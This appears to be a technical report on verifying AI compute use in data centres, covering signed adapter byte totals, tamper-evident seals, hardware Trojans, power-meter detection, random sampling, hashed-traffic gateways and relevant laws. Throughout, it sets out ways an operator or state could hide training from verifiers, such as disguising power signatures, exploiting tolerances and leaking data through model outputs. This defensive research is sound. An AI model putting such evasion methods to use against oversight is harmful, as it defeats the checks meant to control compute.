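The usual defense against physical attacks is an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking past use, because the risk of discovery gives a Prover a reason not to tamper. A promise about future use needs more, such as an enclosure that permanently disables the device when someone breaks in. Ansari compares the first approach to nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable rather than impossible. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

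Seals only work if someone looks at them. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 adapters, one for each accelerator, and the Prover tampers with every adapter on a hidden job. If inspectors choose cards at random and can recognise an opened one, their chances are as follows:

| Accelerators in the hidden job | Cards to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
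| 100 | About 3,000 |

Inspections therefore suit the large jobs that matter most for a compute threshold. The Verifier has to choose the cards itself and reach them before the Prover can swap them. It also needs a record of every replacement, because the Prover could destroy a card and claim it had failed.

### Faults built into the chip

A seal cannot reveal a problem that existed before the enclosure was closed, such as a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip's circuits. In an adapter, a Trojan might stop the byte counter whenever a packet carried a certain mark. The total would then be wrong even though the firmware was genuine, the counting program was correct and the key was safe.

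The risk is greatest during design and manufacture, according to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025). Most companies that design chips send their layouts to another company's factory and, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out, depend on it to build exactly what they drew. A Trojan can stay inactive until a particular signal arrives, so ordinary tests may miss it. A software update may not be able to remove it. The European research network HiPEAC notes that nobody has conclusively documented a real case. That could mean such attacks are rare or hard to find.

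Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the available defences and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues, citing that survey, name three routes open to a highly capable adversary, none of which anyone could patch after the chips were in use:

- **A malicious component in the design.** Chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the design, but the two would match if the Trojan was already in the design.
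- **A change to the doping.** Factories add tiny amounts of other elements to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. Altering them can change a circuit without moving any wires, so a scan of the wiring alone could miss it.
- **A substituted chip.** Someone could put a different piece of silicon inside the normal package. A scan might detect this easily, but only if inspectors happened to pick that card.

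Scanning also tends to destroy the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a cryptography workshop, assumes that any thorough analysis does so, so the participants looked for a way to share the work of testing samples. For adapters, the two sides could pick cards at random from each delivery, have separate laboratories take some apart, and install the rest. If the factory had put the same Trojan in every card, one sufficiently thorough analysis would be enough to find it. If only ten cards in 100,000 had it, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

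Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. They also propose that neutral bodies carry out the checks, because chip companies are reluctant to show their designs to a rival government. A small chip that only counts and signs would be easier to examine than a whole DPU, but it would still need access to all the traffic.

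### Two devices instead of one trusted device

Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters to avoid needing a chip that both parties trust. Splitters could also help check byte totals. A splitter would send the same light to two counters, one that the Prover trusts and one that the Verifier trusts, preferably from different manufacturers and factories. A Trojan in one counter would then make the totals differ, unless the other had a matching fault.

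A difference between the two counts would not alone show which counter was wrong, so the agreement would need a procedure for replacing and examining both. The cost depends on where the counters go. A data centre has relatively few links to the outside world, but 100,000 adapters would need 100,000 splitters and twice as many counters. Duplicate counters are therefore more practical at the boundary of a building or a group of chips than at every server.

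### What each arrangement could withstand

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies that want to avoid costs or reporting rules, well-funded non-state groups, and states. Companies would mostly attack software, while non-state groups might also use commercially available tools to extract keys. When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a greater danger than attacks on individual chips.

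Only the ordinary telemetry in the first row of this table exists today, so the other rows contain judgements rather than test results. Each row from the third onwards includes the protections in the rows above it.

| Arrangement | Whom it could plausibly withstand | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing telemetry in restricted-host mode | A tenant or an intruder on the server | The Prover, which controls the card |
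| Open, reviewed counting code in measured and isolated firmware, with prompt updates | A company that will not open its cards | An unpublished firmware flaw, or a physical attack |
| Tamper-evident enclosures, a list of keys and random inspections | A well-funded group, or a state that would have to open many cards | A Trojan from the factory, or a few altered cards |
| Random scanning of chips by both sides | A state that substitutes chips in a noticeable share of the cards | A Trojan in the approved design, or one that scans cannot see |
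| Duplicate counters from separate supply chains | A state that controls one of the manufacturers | Control of both manufacturers, or traffic that bypasses both counters |

For a domestic regulator dealing with a cooperative cloud provider, the second row might be enough, and most of the parts for it already exist. A treaty between rival powers would probably need the last row at the most important links, because either government might be able to influence a chip's designer or factory.

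## How missing or false records could be found

Even if every listed adapter counts correctly and signs every record, a job can still be missing from the records. Its traffic might cross a cable to an unlisted adapter or stay on the scale-up network, or the job might run in a building the Verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work on known chips from hidden clusters. A Prover would choose whichever was easier to conceal, so a Verifier has to look for both.

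Comparing records with each other can expose some undeclared work on known machines. No published design appears to do this with usage records, so the comparisons below are inferred from how networks count traffic.

### Matching both ends of a transfer

If adapter C sends 1,050 terabytes to adapter D in a day, D should report receiving about 1,050 terabytes from C. To check this, the Verifier needs a byte total for each peer, which the sample record does not have. Suppose C and D belong to a ring of four adapters, and something is wrong with 200 terabytes of C's traffic:

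| What happens | What the records show | Would matching catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| C reports sending D only 850 terabytes | D reports receiving 1,050 | Yes |
| C exchanges 200 terabytes with an unlisted machine and reports it | C has a peer that produced no record | Yes |
| C exchanges 200 terabytes with an unlisted machine and leaves it out | Every listed pair matches | No |
| C and D both leave out 200 terabytes that they exchanged | Every listed pair matches | No |

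Comparing total bytes sent with total bytes received across the whole ring would be a weaker check, because the totals would still match if the unlisted machine sent as much as it received.

Because of retransmissions and clock errors, the records from the two ends of a transfer will rarely match exactly. The parties would have to agree on a tolerance, and a Prover could hide traffic up to that limit. A tolerance of one percent of the sample adapter's daily total would allow about 10 terabytes a day, or 120 megabytes per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed only 105 megabytes per second in Google's simulation of training across eight data centres. A dishonest adapter could therefore send an unlisted machine enough data for that kind of training and record it as retransmissions to a listed one. The adapter's counts of lost and repeated packets would justify a tighter tolerance on days when the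 network ran well.

Byte totals for each peer also reveal how the Prover divides its jobs, so the comparison is best done inside a sealed facility that reports only the mismatches.

### Comparing adapters with switches

An adapter's cable normally runs to a port on a network switch, which keeps its own traffic totals. The adapter and the port count the same packets, including retransmitted ones, so their totals should agree much more closely than those of two distant adapters.

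Switch totals can also reveal machines that produce no records. Suppose a switch has 64 ports, of which 56 lead to listed adapters and six to other switches. The other two should be unused, so traffic on either would mean something is missing from the list. It might be a hidden server, or just a SuperNIC that nobody had switched to DPU mode.

The switch would have to sign its totals, so its keys and firmware would raise the same questions as the adapter's. This comparison would also miss traffic on a cable that joins two servers directly, because that traffic never passes through a switch.

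### A record for every device and period

The Verifier should know how many records to expect. With 10,000 adapters and daily records, a 30-day month produces 300,000 records. An adapter with no traffic should sign an idle statement, so that the Verifier never mistakes a missing record for an idle day. An adapter without power cannot sign anything, but its next record should show the restart and the length of the gap.

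Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI chips that sign certificates of their work. Each chip would keep a protected count of its certificates, and the Verifier could request that count with a fresh nonce. The processor that coordinates a cluster could also list the cluster's members, so a chip that the Prover left out of its declaration would still appear there.

As noted earlier, though, accelerators can be busy while their adapter is idle.

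### When one Prover controls every device

These comparisons work only if at least one of the devices reports accurate counts. A Prover that had compromised all its adapters and switches could calculate one consistent set of false totals and have each device sign its part. Bytes sent would match bytes received, the switch totals would match the adapter totals, and no record would be missing.

The comparisons still make cheating harder. To hide traffic between servers on two different switches, the Prover would have to alter at least four devices instead of one. Letting inspectors attach their own counters to a few randomly chosen links would also help, because the false totals would then have to match real traffic on links the Prover could not predict.

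But a Prover can keep traffic out of the records without falsifying any of them, by running a separate cable between unlisted adapters. To find this omission, the Verifier has to start by checking the chips instead of the traffic.

### Adding up a month of chip-hours

Compute accounting starts with what the known chips could have done. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available (10,000 × 24 × 30). The Prover then has to account for them:

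| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training run on 6,000 chips for 25 days | 3,600,000 |
| Chatbot service on 2,500 chips all month | 1,800,000 |
| Smaller jobs | 900,000 |
| Maintenance and repairs | 150,000 |
| Signed idle time | 550,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |
| Total | 7,200,000 |

The unexplained remainder is 2.8% of the total, enough for 2.9 × 10²³ operations at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. A Prover that hid this much every month would need almost three years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the Verifier might reasonably tolerate it.

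The Verifier should also check the rows that already have an explanation. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's figures for training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 144 failures in this month. If each failure put an eight-chip server out of service for a day, repairs would take about 28,000 chip-hours. That would leave 122,000 chip-hours for planned maintenance, or about 12 hours per chip. The Verifier could compare that figure with work orders.

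Petrie and colleagues describe the same kind of sum for their trusted processors, which could directly confirm that a chip was idle or offline. With usage records from adapters, most of the table would depend on the Prover's declarations. The records would show when each adapter was busy, but not which job was using it.

### How a slow job can hide another

The largest row is also the best place to hide a secret job. Suppose the Prover says that its training run achieved 35% of the chips' peak speed and took 25 days. If the software really achieved 45%, the run finished in 19.4 days. The Prover could use the same 6,000 chips for a secret job during the other 5.6 days and declare it as part of the first run. The adapters would stay busy throughout, every chip-hour would be accounted for, and the secret job would get 800,000 chip-hours, four times the unexplained remainder. Doing this every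 month would reach the European threshold in less than nine months.

To prevent this, the Verifier could assume that declared work ran efficiently, an option that Baker and colleagues discuss:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best realistic utilisation)

If 45% is the best realistic efficiency, the training run accounts for only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the Prover would have to explain the other 800,000. But an honest Prover with slow software would face the same demand, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving it technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

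Choosing the right utilisation figure is difficult because utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Re-running a sample of the declared job would show how fast the job can run. A Prover could respond by submitting code padded with calculations it never performed, or by claiming to have run the same job twice.

### What power meters add

A power meter that the Prover does not control can check the statements that chips were idle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report that a fully loaded A100, an older Nvidia chip, draws about 370 watts. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they measured 63 to 96 watts for idle A100s. At those rates, the 550,000 idle chip-hours in the table would use at most 53 megawatt-hours, compared with about 204 at full load. Meters on each rack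 should show this difference easily. On a single meter for the whole building, the difference would be only about 6% of the chips' consumption, and uncertainty about the other jobs could hide it.

It is much harder to tell from power use how many operations a busy chip performed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the numbers it was multiplying. The Verifier has to accept readings up to the higher figure. If a Prover's declared work uses the lower figure, it stays 1.09 picojoules per operation below that limit. A hidden operation in 8-bit arithmetic can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can leave enough energy for about two hidden ones.

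Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they express capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. A real schedule might not reach this upper bound, but one schedule they constructed could hide at least 41%.

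The strictest additional checks, which include re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9%. If the same share applied to the 10,000 chips above, a hidden job could still perform 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month and reach the European threshold in less than seven months.

Power use can also reveal training, because chips alternate between calculating at high power and communicating at lower power. On simulated data, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of a data centre's total power, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings per second. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, the disguise almost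 doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

This method suits a site that declares only inference, since a declared training run would produce the same rhythm as a hidden one. Other repetitive work could cause false alarms. The detector covered cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would need a wider range to find the 6.2-second steps estimated for Llama 3.1.

A probe on every chip gives much more detail. On a single H200, Kimpson's current monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 820,000 false alarms a month, so a Verifier could investigate only those that lasted or recurred.

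The monitor also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### Chips, cables and people

Meters cannot cover a building that nobody has declared, and they may not explain an anomaly that they detect. Other evidence can fill some of these gaps:

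| Evidence | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Busy chips declared idle; training at a site that declares only inference | Work hidden inside a declared job; chips on an unmetered supply |
| Chip inventories | Chips that left a declared site or never arrived | Misuse of chips that are where they should be |
| Cable inspections | Unlisted adapters and switches; direct links between servers | Changes made after the inspectors leave |
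| Staff reporting | Secret jobs, false declarations and hidden sites | Plans known only to a small, loyal group |

An inventory would track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples, though chips sold before the inventory began would be hard to trace. Small gaps matter because the industry is so large. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 1% were missing and performed like H100s, those roughly 40,000 chips could reach the European threshold in about a week.

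Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator could show that all the devices it bought for a data centre are connected to each other, which would prove that none had gone elsewhere. Authenticated adapters might support a similar check.

Verifiers can also look for hidden sites without the Prover's help. According to Ansari, infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, though verifiers cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation by power and heat alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think such unilateral methods can show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power, but are of limited use for checking whether the state follows rules about what the computers do.

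Inside a known building, inspectors could follow the network cables from a random selection of servers and compare every connection with the declared list. They should also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, either of which could supply chips that the power readings don't cover. Nuclear inspectors visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

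A hidden job also needs people to order the chips, lay the cables, maintain the servers and write the training code. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and that count may not include the staff who ran the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to an office that the Verifier has secured, with visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who reported something. Employees could also check the declarations about their own work. For example, a technician who had connected 200 servers might notice that a declaration listed only 180.

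It is hard to know how well this would work against a government that chose a few trusted people and watched them closely. Automation could also reduce the number of people who need to know.

### Checking a random sample

The Verifier can also challenge the Prover to open a random sample of its records, as described earlier. If a share *p* of the records is false, one random challenge misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* challenges all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one is:

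1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with a probability of 96%. Here is what the same number of challenges would achieve for the 10,000 adapters above, if the Prover falsified every daily record of the adapters on a hidden job:

| Hidden job | False records | Share of 300,000 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
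| 1,000 adapters for 30 days | 30,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 100 adapters for 3 days | 300 | 0.1% | 96% |
| 10 adapters for 3 days | 30 | 0.01% | 27% |

The Prover must commit to the records before anyone selects the sample. Otherwise, it could wait for the list of challenges, write accurate records for those 3,200 cases and falsify the rest, and no number of challenges would detect this. The selection must also be unpredictable, for example by using a joint coin flip after the Prover has published the month's hashes. A record that the Prover claims to have lost should count as a failed challenge, since the Prover could otherwise hide false records by claiming to have lost them.

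The formula assumes that the Verifier recognises every false record it checks. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the Prover has to supply the traffic behind a hash, and a separate facility can check that traffic against the declared computation. A usage record has no such data behind it, so the Verifier would have to compare it with a peer's record or with readings from a switch or power meter. If that comparison exposes only half of the false records, the 96% falls to 80%. If the Prover has falsified all the evidence consistently, it falls to zero.

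The formula also covers only the records in the committed set. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared hardware out of their design. A job run on undeclared hardware adds no false records to the set, so *p* stays at zero and no number of challenges will find it.

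## What auditors, regulators and treaty partners could rely on

An auditor, a regulator and a rival government would use signed byte totals against different opponents, and they can live with different mistakes. No audit standard, law or treaty has set an acceptable error for such records, so the last column of this table is a judgement:

| Who checks | Who might cheat | Example of a rule | Errors they could accept |
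|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor | A company protecting its reputation | A training run used at most 6 million GPU-hours | A few percent, if invoices explain the difference |
| A domestic regulator | A company avoiding a legal duty | Developers must report runs above 10²⁵ operations | Many false alarms, because each one leads only to a question |
| A rival state | A government and its companies working together | No training above a set size, or no unapproved models | Very few of either kind, because a false accusation could end the treaty |

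### An auditor checking a company's claim

Suppose a developer promises that a training run used at most 6 million GPU-hours and hires an auditor to confirm it. The developer rented 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and the servers' adapters show activity over 30 days, so the run used at most 5.76 million GPU-hours on those servers.

The auditor can compare this figure with the cloud provider's invoice, which is good evidence because the provider would lose money by understating the hours. If the two figures differ by 2%, the auditor can ask both companies why. The signature helps modestly by showing that neither company edited the records after they were signed.

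The records would not show further training at another provider, so the auditor would also need the developer's accounts. A developer that owns its data centre has no invoice, so the auditor would have to rely on electricity bills and chip purchase records instead.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

A regulator deals with companies that did not ask for an audit, but it can question staff, demand documents and impose fines. Heim and colleagues propose that it also rely on cloud providers, much as financial regulators rely on banks to identify customers and keep records of payments.

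Under this proposal, providers would identify the company behind each large account and keep high-level data on its compute use, much of it from their billing logs. Governments could receive anonymous statistics about national trends, but individual customers' details would stay with the provider unless a law or warrant required their release. For very large training runs, the law could require the provider to report without being asked. After an accident, the records would help investigators identify the system's developer.

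Heim and colleagues distinguish this record keeping from verification, in which the provider checks a customer's claims about its work. Providers could also secure models against theft and cut off customers that break the rules. Providers could probably estimate how much computing a job used and tell whether it was training a model, but they could not check what data went into it without access to the customer's code and data.

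Ansari describes a related proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier for an H100, a job reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 6.9 million chip-hours. A perfectly efficient job in 8-bit arithmetic would need only 1.4 million. A provider that issued a warning at 1.4 million would catch every job that reached the threshold on its own H100s, but it would also flag many customers far below the threshold. A regulator could accept those false alarms because its next step would be to ask for an explanation.

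Providers could narrow the list by classifying the work. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power and network bandwidth to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That accuracy comes from tests under cooperative conditions, and the experiments described earlier suggest that deliberate disguise would lower it.

The proposal has two gaps. First, a developer could split its work among providers, so Heim and colleagues want a standard format that lets regulators combine the reports. Second, some AI companies own their data centres or have close partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but the record keeper would then have an interest in the result. Signed adapter records would help most in this case, because the company could not rewrite them later without being detected.

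### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of training. Under its annex on technical documentation, developers of general-purpose models must state the training time and the computing resources they used, such as the number of operations. Developers supply these figures themselves, without a signature from any device.

Another European law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, already requires byte totals. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must file annual energy reports, which Heim and colleagues mention, and the directive requires these reports to include the year's incoming and outgoing data traffic. The totals are unsigned and cover a whole site for a whole year, so they would be of little use for checking a training run, but the requirement shows that lawmakers do not regard traffic volumes as too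 sensitive to request.

The main US state laws concern safety practices. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws of New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits in Illinois. Neither article lists a usage record among the duties.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Documentation of training computation, and extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
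| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | Annual totals for energy and data traffic at larger data centres |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
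| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on large training runs and clusters, and identity checks on foreign cloud customers |

The Illinois audits may offer the best opportunity to introduce usage records. If a developer makes a promise about computing in its safety framework, such as to stop a run at a certain size, an auditor could ask for signed records as evidence. The revoked federal order is also a useful precedent because it defined a large cluster partly by its network speed, which had to exceed 100 gigabits per second.

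Training thresholds miss a growing part of what makes AI systems capable. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that both the European threshold and the revoked American one ignore inference. A developer can often get better answers from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with enough computing at inference. Records of total compute use would cover both training and inference, though they might not show which was which.

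### Why totals are too little for many treaties

A treaty between rival states might contain rules that have little to do with quantity. Cankaya gives these examples:

- Developers keep their models' written reasoning readable to humans.
- Developers register every version of a model, including those saved during training.
- Nobody runs a model that has not passed agreed tests, even inside the company.
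- Nobody uses AI for banned purposes, such as covert influence campaigns or fraud.

Two data centres could use the same chips to run the same approved model, one to answer customers' questions and the other to write propaganda for a covert campaign. If they process similar amounts of text, their recorded bytes, peers and hours will match, and a verifier could not tell, even from perfectly accurate totals, which one is breaking the treaty.

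Cankaya regards this kind of violation as the hardest to detect and designs a system with it in mind. The system would record evidence that uniquely identifies every pass of data through a model. A Verifier could later check this evidence against new rules, or use better software to find tricks it had missed. Usage records do not allow this, because a Verifier cannot recover information that the counter did not record.

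Cankaya also assumes that a government and all its companies may work together and have the best hacking abilities in the world, but even such a Prover wants to stay hidden. Cankaya takes a model of "covert adversaries" from cryptography, in which cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a Prover would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

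Imperfect evidence is useful as long as the Verifier can act on it. Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether its cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse, but if it excuses them all, it will not deter cheating. The two sides would have to test how often honest systems produce mismatches and agree on how to investigate them. Byte totals are harder to judge than stored data, which either matches its hash or does not, because the tolerance they need gives a cheater a plausible excuse.

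### The case for totals as a first layer

This objection is weaker for rules about quantity, such as a cap on the traffic between groups of chips, where a detailed record of every model output would add little to a simple count.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studies limits on the connections between groups of accelerators. It describes these limits as similar to network taps but less involved, because they use only information about the communication, never its contents. MIRI tested the idea on accelerators and found that limited bandwidth affects training and inference differently. This supports making bandwidth limits a rule, but it does not show that totals can identify work on an unrestricted network.

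Totals also expose less if they are stolen. A year of usage records would reveal information about the Prover's business, but not customers' conversations. A scheme that lets a Verifier demand original traffic later requires the Prover to store that traffic, including what customers wrote, and a thief could then read it. Many AI services that emphasise privacy promise to delete conversations immediately, and they could not keep that promise under such a scheme.

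The records also take up much less storage than the original traffic. One-minute records from 100,000 adapters take up about 10.5 terabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the original outgoing traffic from a data centre of similar size could take up as much as 1,260,000 terabytes.

A treaty could therefore collect totals everywhere and use hashed traffic at the sites that matter most. The Verifier should still choose some sites at random for closer checks. If only suspicious totals led to a closer check, a Prover could avoid one by keeping its totals unremarkable.

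### How hashed traffic works

The main alternative to counting traffic is to hash all of it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. Its design assumes that guards and inspections have ruled out every other route. Outgoing traffic would pass through it roughly like this:

1. A component called an active warden rewrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message. It sets empty space to zero and replaces values such as port numbers with random ones from a joint coin flip.
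2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, to remove messages hidden in their timing.
3. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets.
4. The hash leaves on an optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the Prover a copy, so it can calculate the same hash itself and confirm that nothing else went out.
5. Both sides store the hash. The Prover also stores the original data, or enough information to recreate it.

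The warden keeps a table of the port numbers it has replaced, so that replies still reach the right program. Incoming traffic goes through similar steps in the other direction.

Suppose the device makes one hash for every 150 packets and each packet carries one token of an answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The Prover has to keep track of which tokens each hash covers. When the Verifier later challenges the first hash, the Prover sends both prompts and the matching parts of the answers to an isolated facility like the one described earlier. The facility checks that the data produces the same hash, then runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answers.

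If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the Prover fails the challenge. If the hash matches but the model gives different answers, the Prover may have lied about the job or the rerun may have gone wrong, so the two sides have to investigate.

The number of packets per hash also affects secrecy. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this and cut the Verifier's storage from an upper estimate of 200 petabytes a year to about two.

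### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

With signed totals, both sides have to trust the same card. In the Secure Gateway Device, each side relies on its own processors and monitors the other's. If the Verifier's processor sent stolen data in place of a hash, the Prover would notice the wrong value. If the Prover's equipment changed a hash on the way out, the Verifier's processor would detect the change through another splitter.

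The two sides still have to agree that the splitters and fibres are what they seem, but these contain no computer and are much easier to inspect than a chip. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### What could still get past the gateway

A gateway at the edge of a data centre makes it harder to get the results of a hidden job out, but it does not stop the job from running inside. This works well for a large model, whose weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, but less well for a job whose result is one short answer.

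Cankaya and colleagues identify the model's answers as the most serious leak. Running a model twice can produce slightly different numbers, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and a Prover could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the Prover controls every answer and all the GPUs are busy. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the AI company DeepSeek has published such software for a large model.

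Other leaks are much smaller. A Prover could pretend that a server had failed partway through an answer and encode a message in the point where it stopped. With 96 failures a day, the normal rate for 200,000 GPUs, this would leak about one kilobit a day.

Messages going into the data centre are a bigger problem, because the design puts no limit on what a customer's prompt can hide. A Prover could use ordinary prompts to send instructions to a hidden job.

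Encryption can also obstruct verification. The Prover can usually store the keys and let the facility decrypt the traffic later. But if a protected area of a processor creates the keys and never releases them, even the Prover cannot recover the original data.

### Taps inside the data centre and their estimated cost

Taps on the networks inside a data centre could catch hidden jobs more directly, but the volume of traffic makes this difficult. In an example from Cankaya, a group of 256 GPUs answering queries sends less than one gigabit per second to the outside world. The links that join the same group to others for training can carry about 205,000 gigabits per second.

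Nobody could store that much data, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to select one at random. The Prover would not know which link the Verifier was recording. Even a small sample would be useful, because a gradient is so long and detailed that it practically identifies the training step that produced it. The Prover would then have to show that a declared job could produce the same gradient.

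Here are Cankaya's estimates of the initial cost, as a share of the cost of the data centre:

| Where the taps go | Estimated cost | What they could record |
|---|---|---|
| North-south links | Under 0.01% | Prompts, answers, files and commands |
| Storage network | About 0.3–0.5% | Models, training data and saved copies |
| Optical links among accelerators | About 0.2–1.5% | Random samples of gradients and other intermediate results |

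The first figure comes from Cankaya's calculation for a site with 200,000 GPUs, which allows for 100 times the expected traffic. The site would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimates cover the tapping equipment but not the guards and inspections that the scheme also needs, so a complete system would cost more.

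The estimates for the inner networks are less certain. A splitter diverts some of the light, and data from Meta suggests that many links in use have little light to spare. Adding splitters might therefore cause more links to fail, which can interrupt a training run. Inside a rack with copper links, taps miss much the same traffic as network adapters do.

### What engineers built and tested in 2026

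Nobody has built a complete Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers had already built active wardens that work at that speed, but those rely on a device that one party controls.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British hardware company Amodo Design, reports the most useful test so far, which measured how fast a server could hash traffic on a link of 400 gigabits per second. With the two fastest hashing methods, a server with 32 processor cores could keep up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with the smallest packets. A separate server for every link would also take up a lot of space in a data centre with more than 10,000 links, so Amodo Design expects some plans to need specialised chips.

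Amodo Design also tried the hashing on a BlueField-3 DPU. The card's 16 processor cores were too slow, and its encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because every packet passed through the card's memory twice. The company concluded that the DPU was not viable. This is a strong practical argument for totals, because the same card already counts bytes at full speed in its port circuits.

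The two fastest methods have a drawback for treaties because both use a secret key, and neither is designed to stop a key holder from finding two messages with the same hash. In the Secure Gateway Device, the Prover has to recalculate every hash, so it would need the key and might then be able to replace the original data. BLAKE3, the tested method that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

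According to MIRI, Amodo Design has built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays of accelerators. It is meant to enforce a limit rather than sign totals, but it is probably the closest anyone has come to using DPUs for this kind of agreement.

*Fides*, an open-source program, tests the cryptographic steps on simulated data. In its demonstration, an operator hides one training step in each batch of permitted work and declares everything as inference. A random check has about a 46% chance of catching this in any one batch, and the chance rises to more than 99.7% over ten batches. These figures show that the sampling works as the mathematics predicts, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on real network traffic.

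### Records made by the accelerator itself

A record from the accelerator could show directly how many operations a chip performed, which adapters and taps can show only indirectly. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would reduce a usage allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

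Ansari rates on-chip meters as needing more research and cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. On-chip records are therefore a poor choice for an agreement that has to start soon, though they could eventually replace much of the guesswork about batch sizes and efficiency.

| | Signed totals | Hashed traffic | On-chip records |
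|---|---|---|---|
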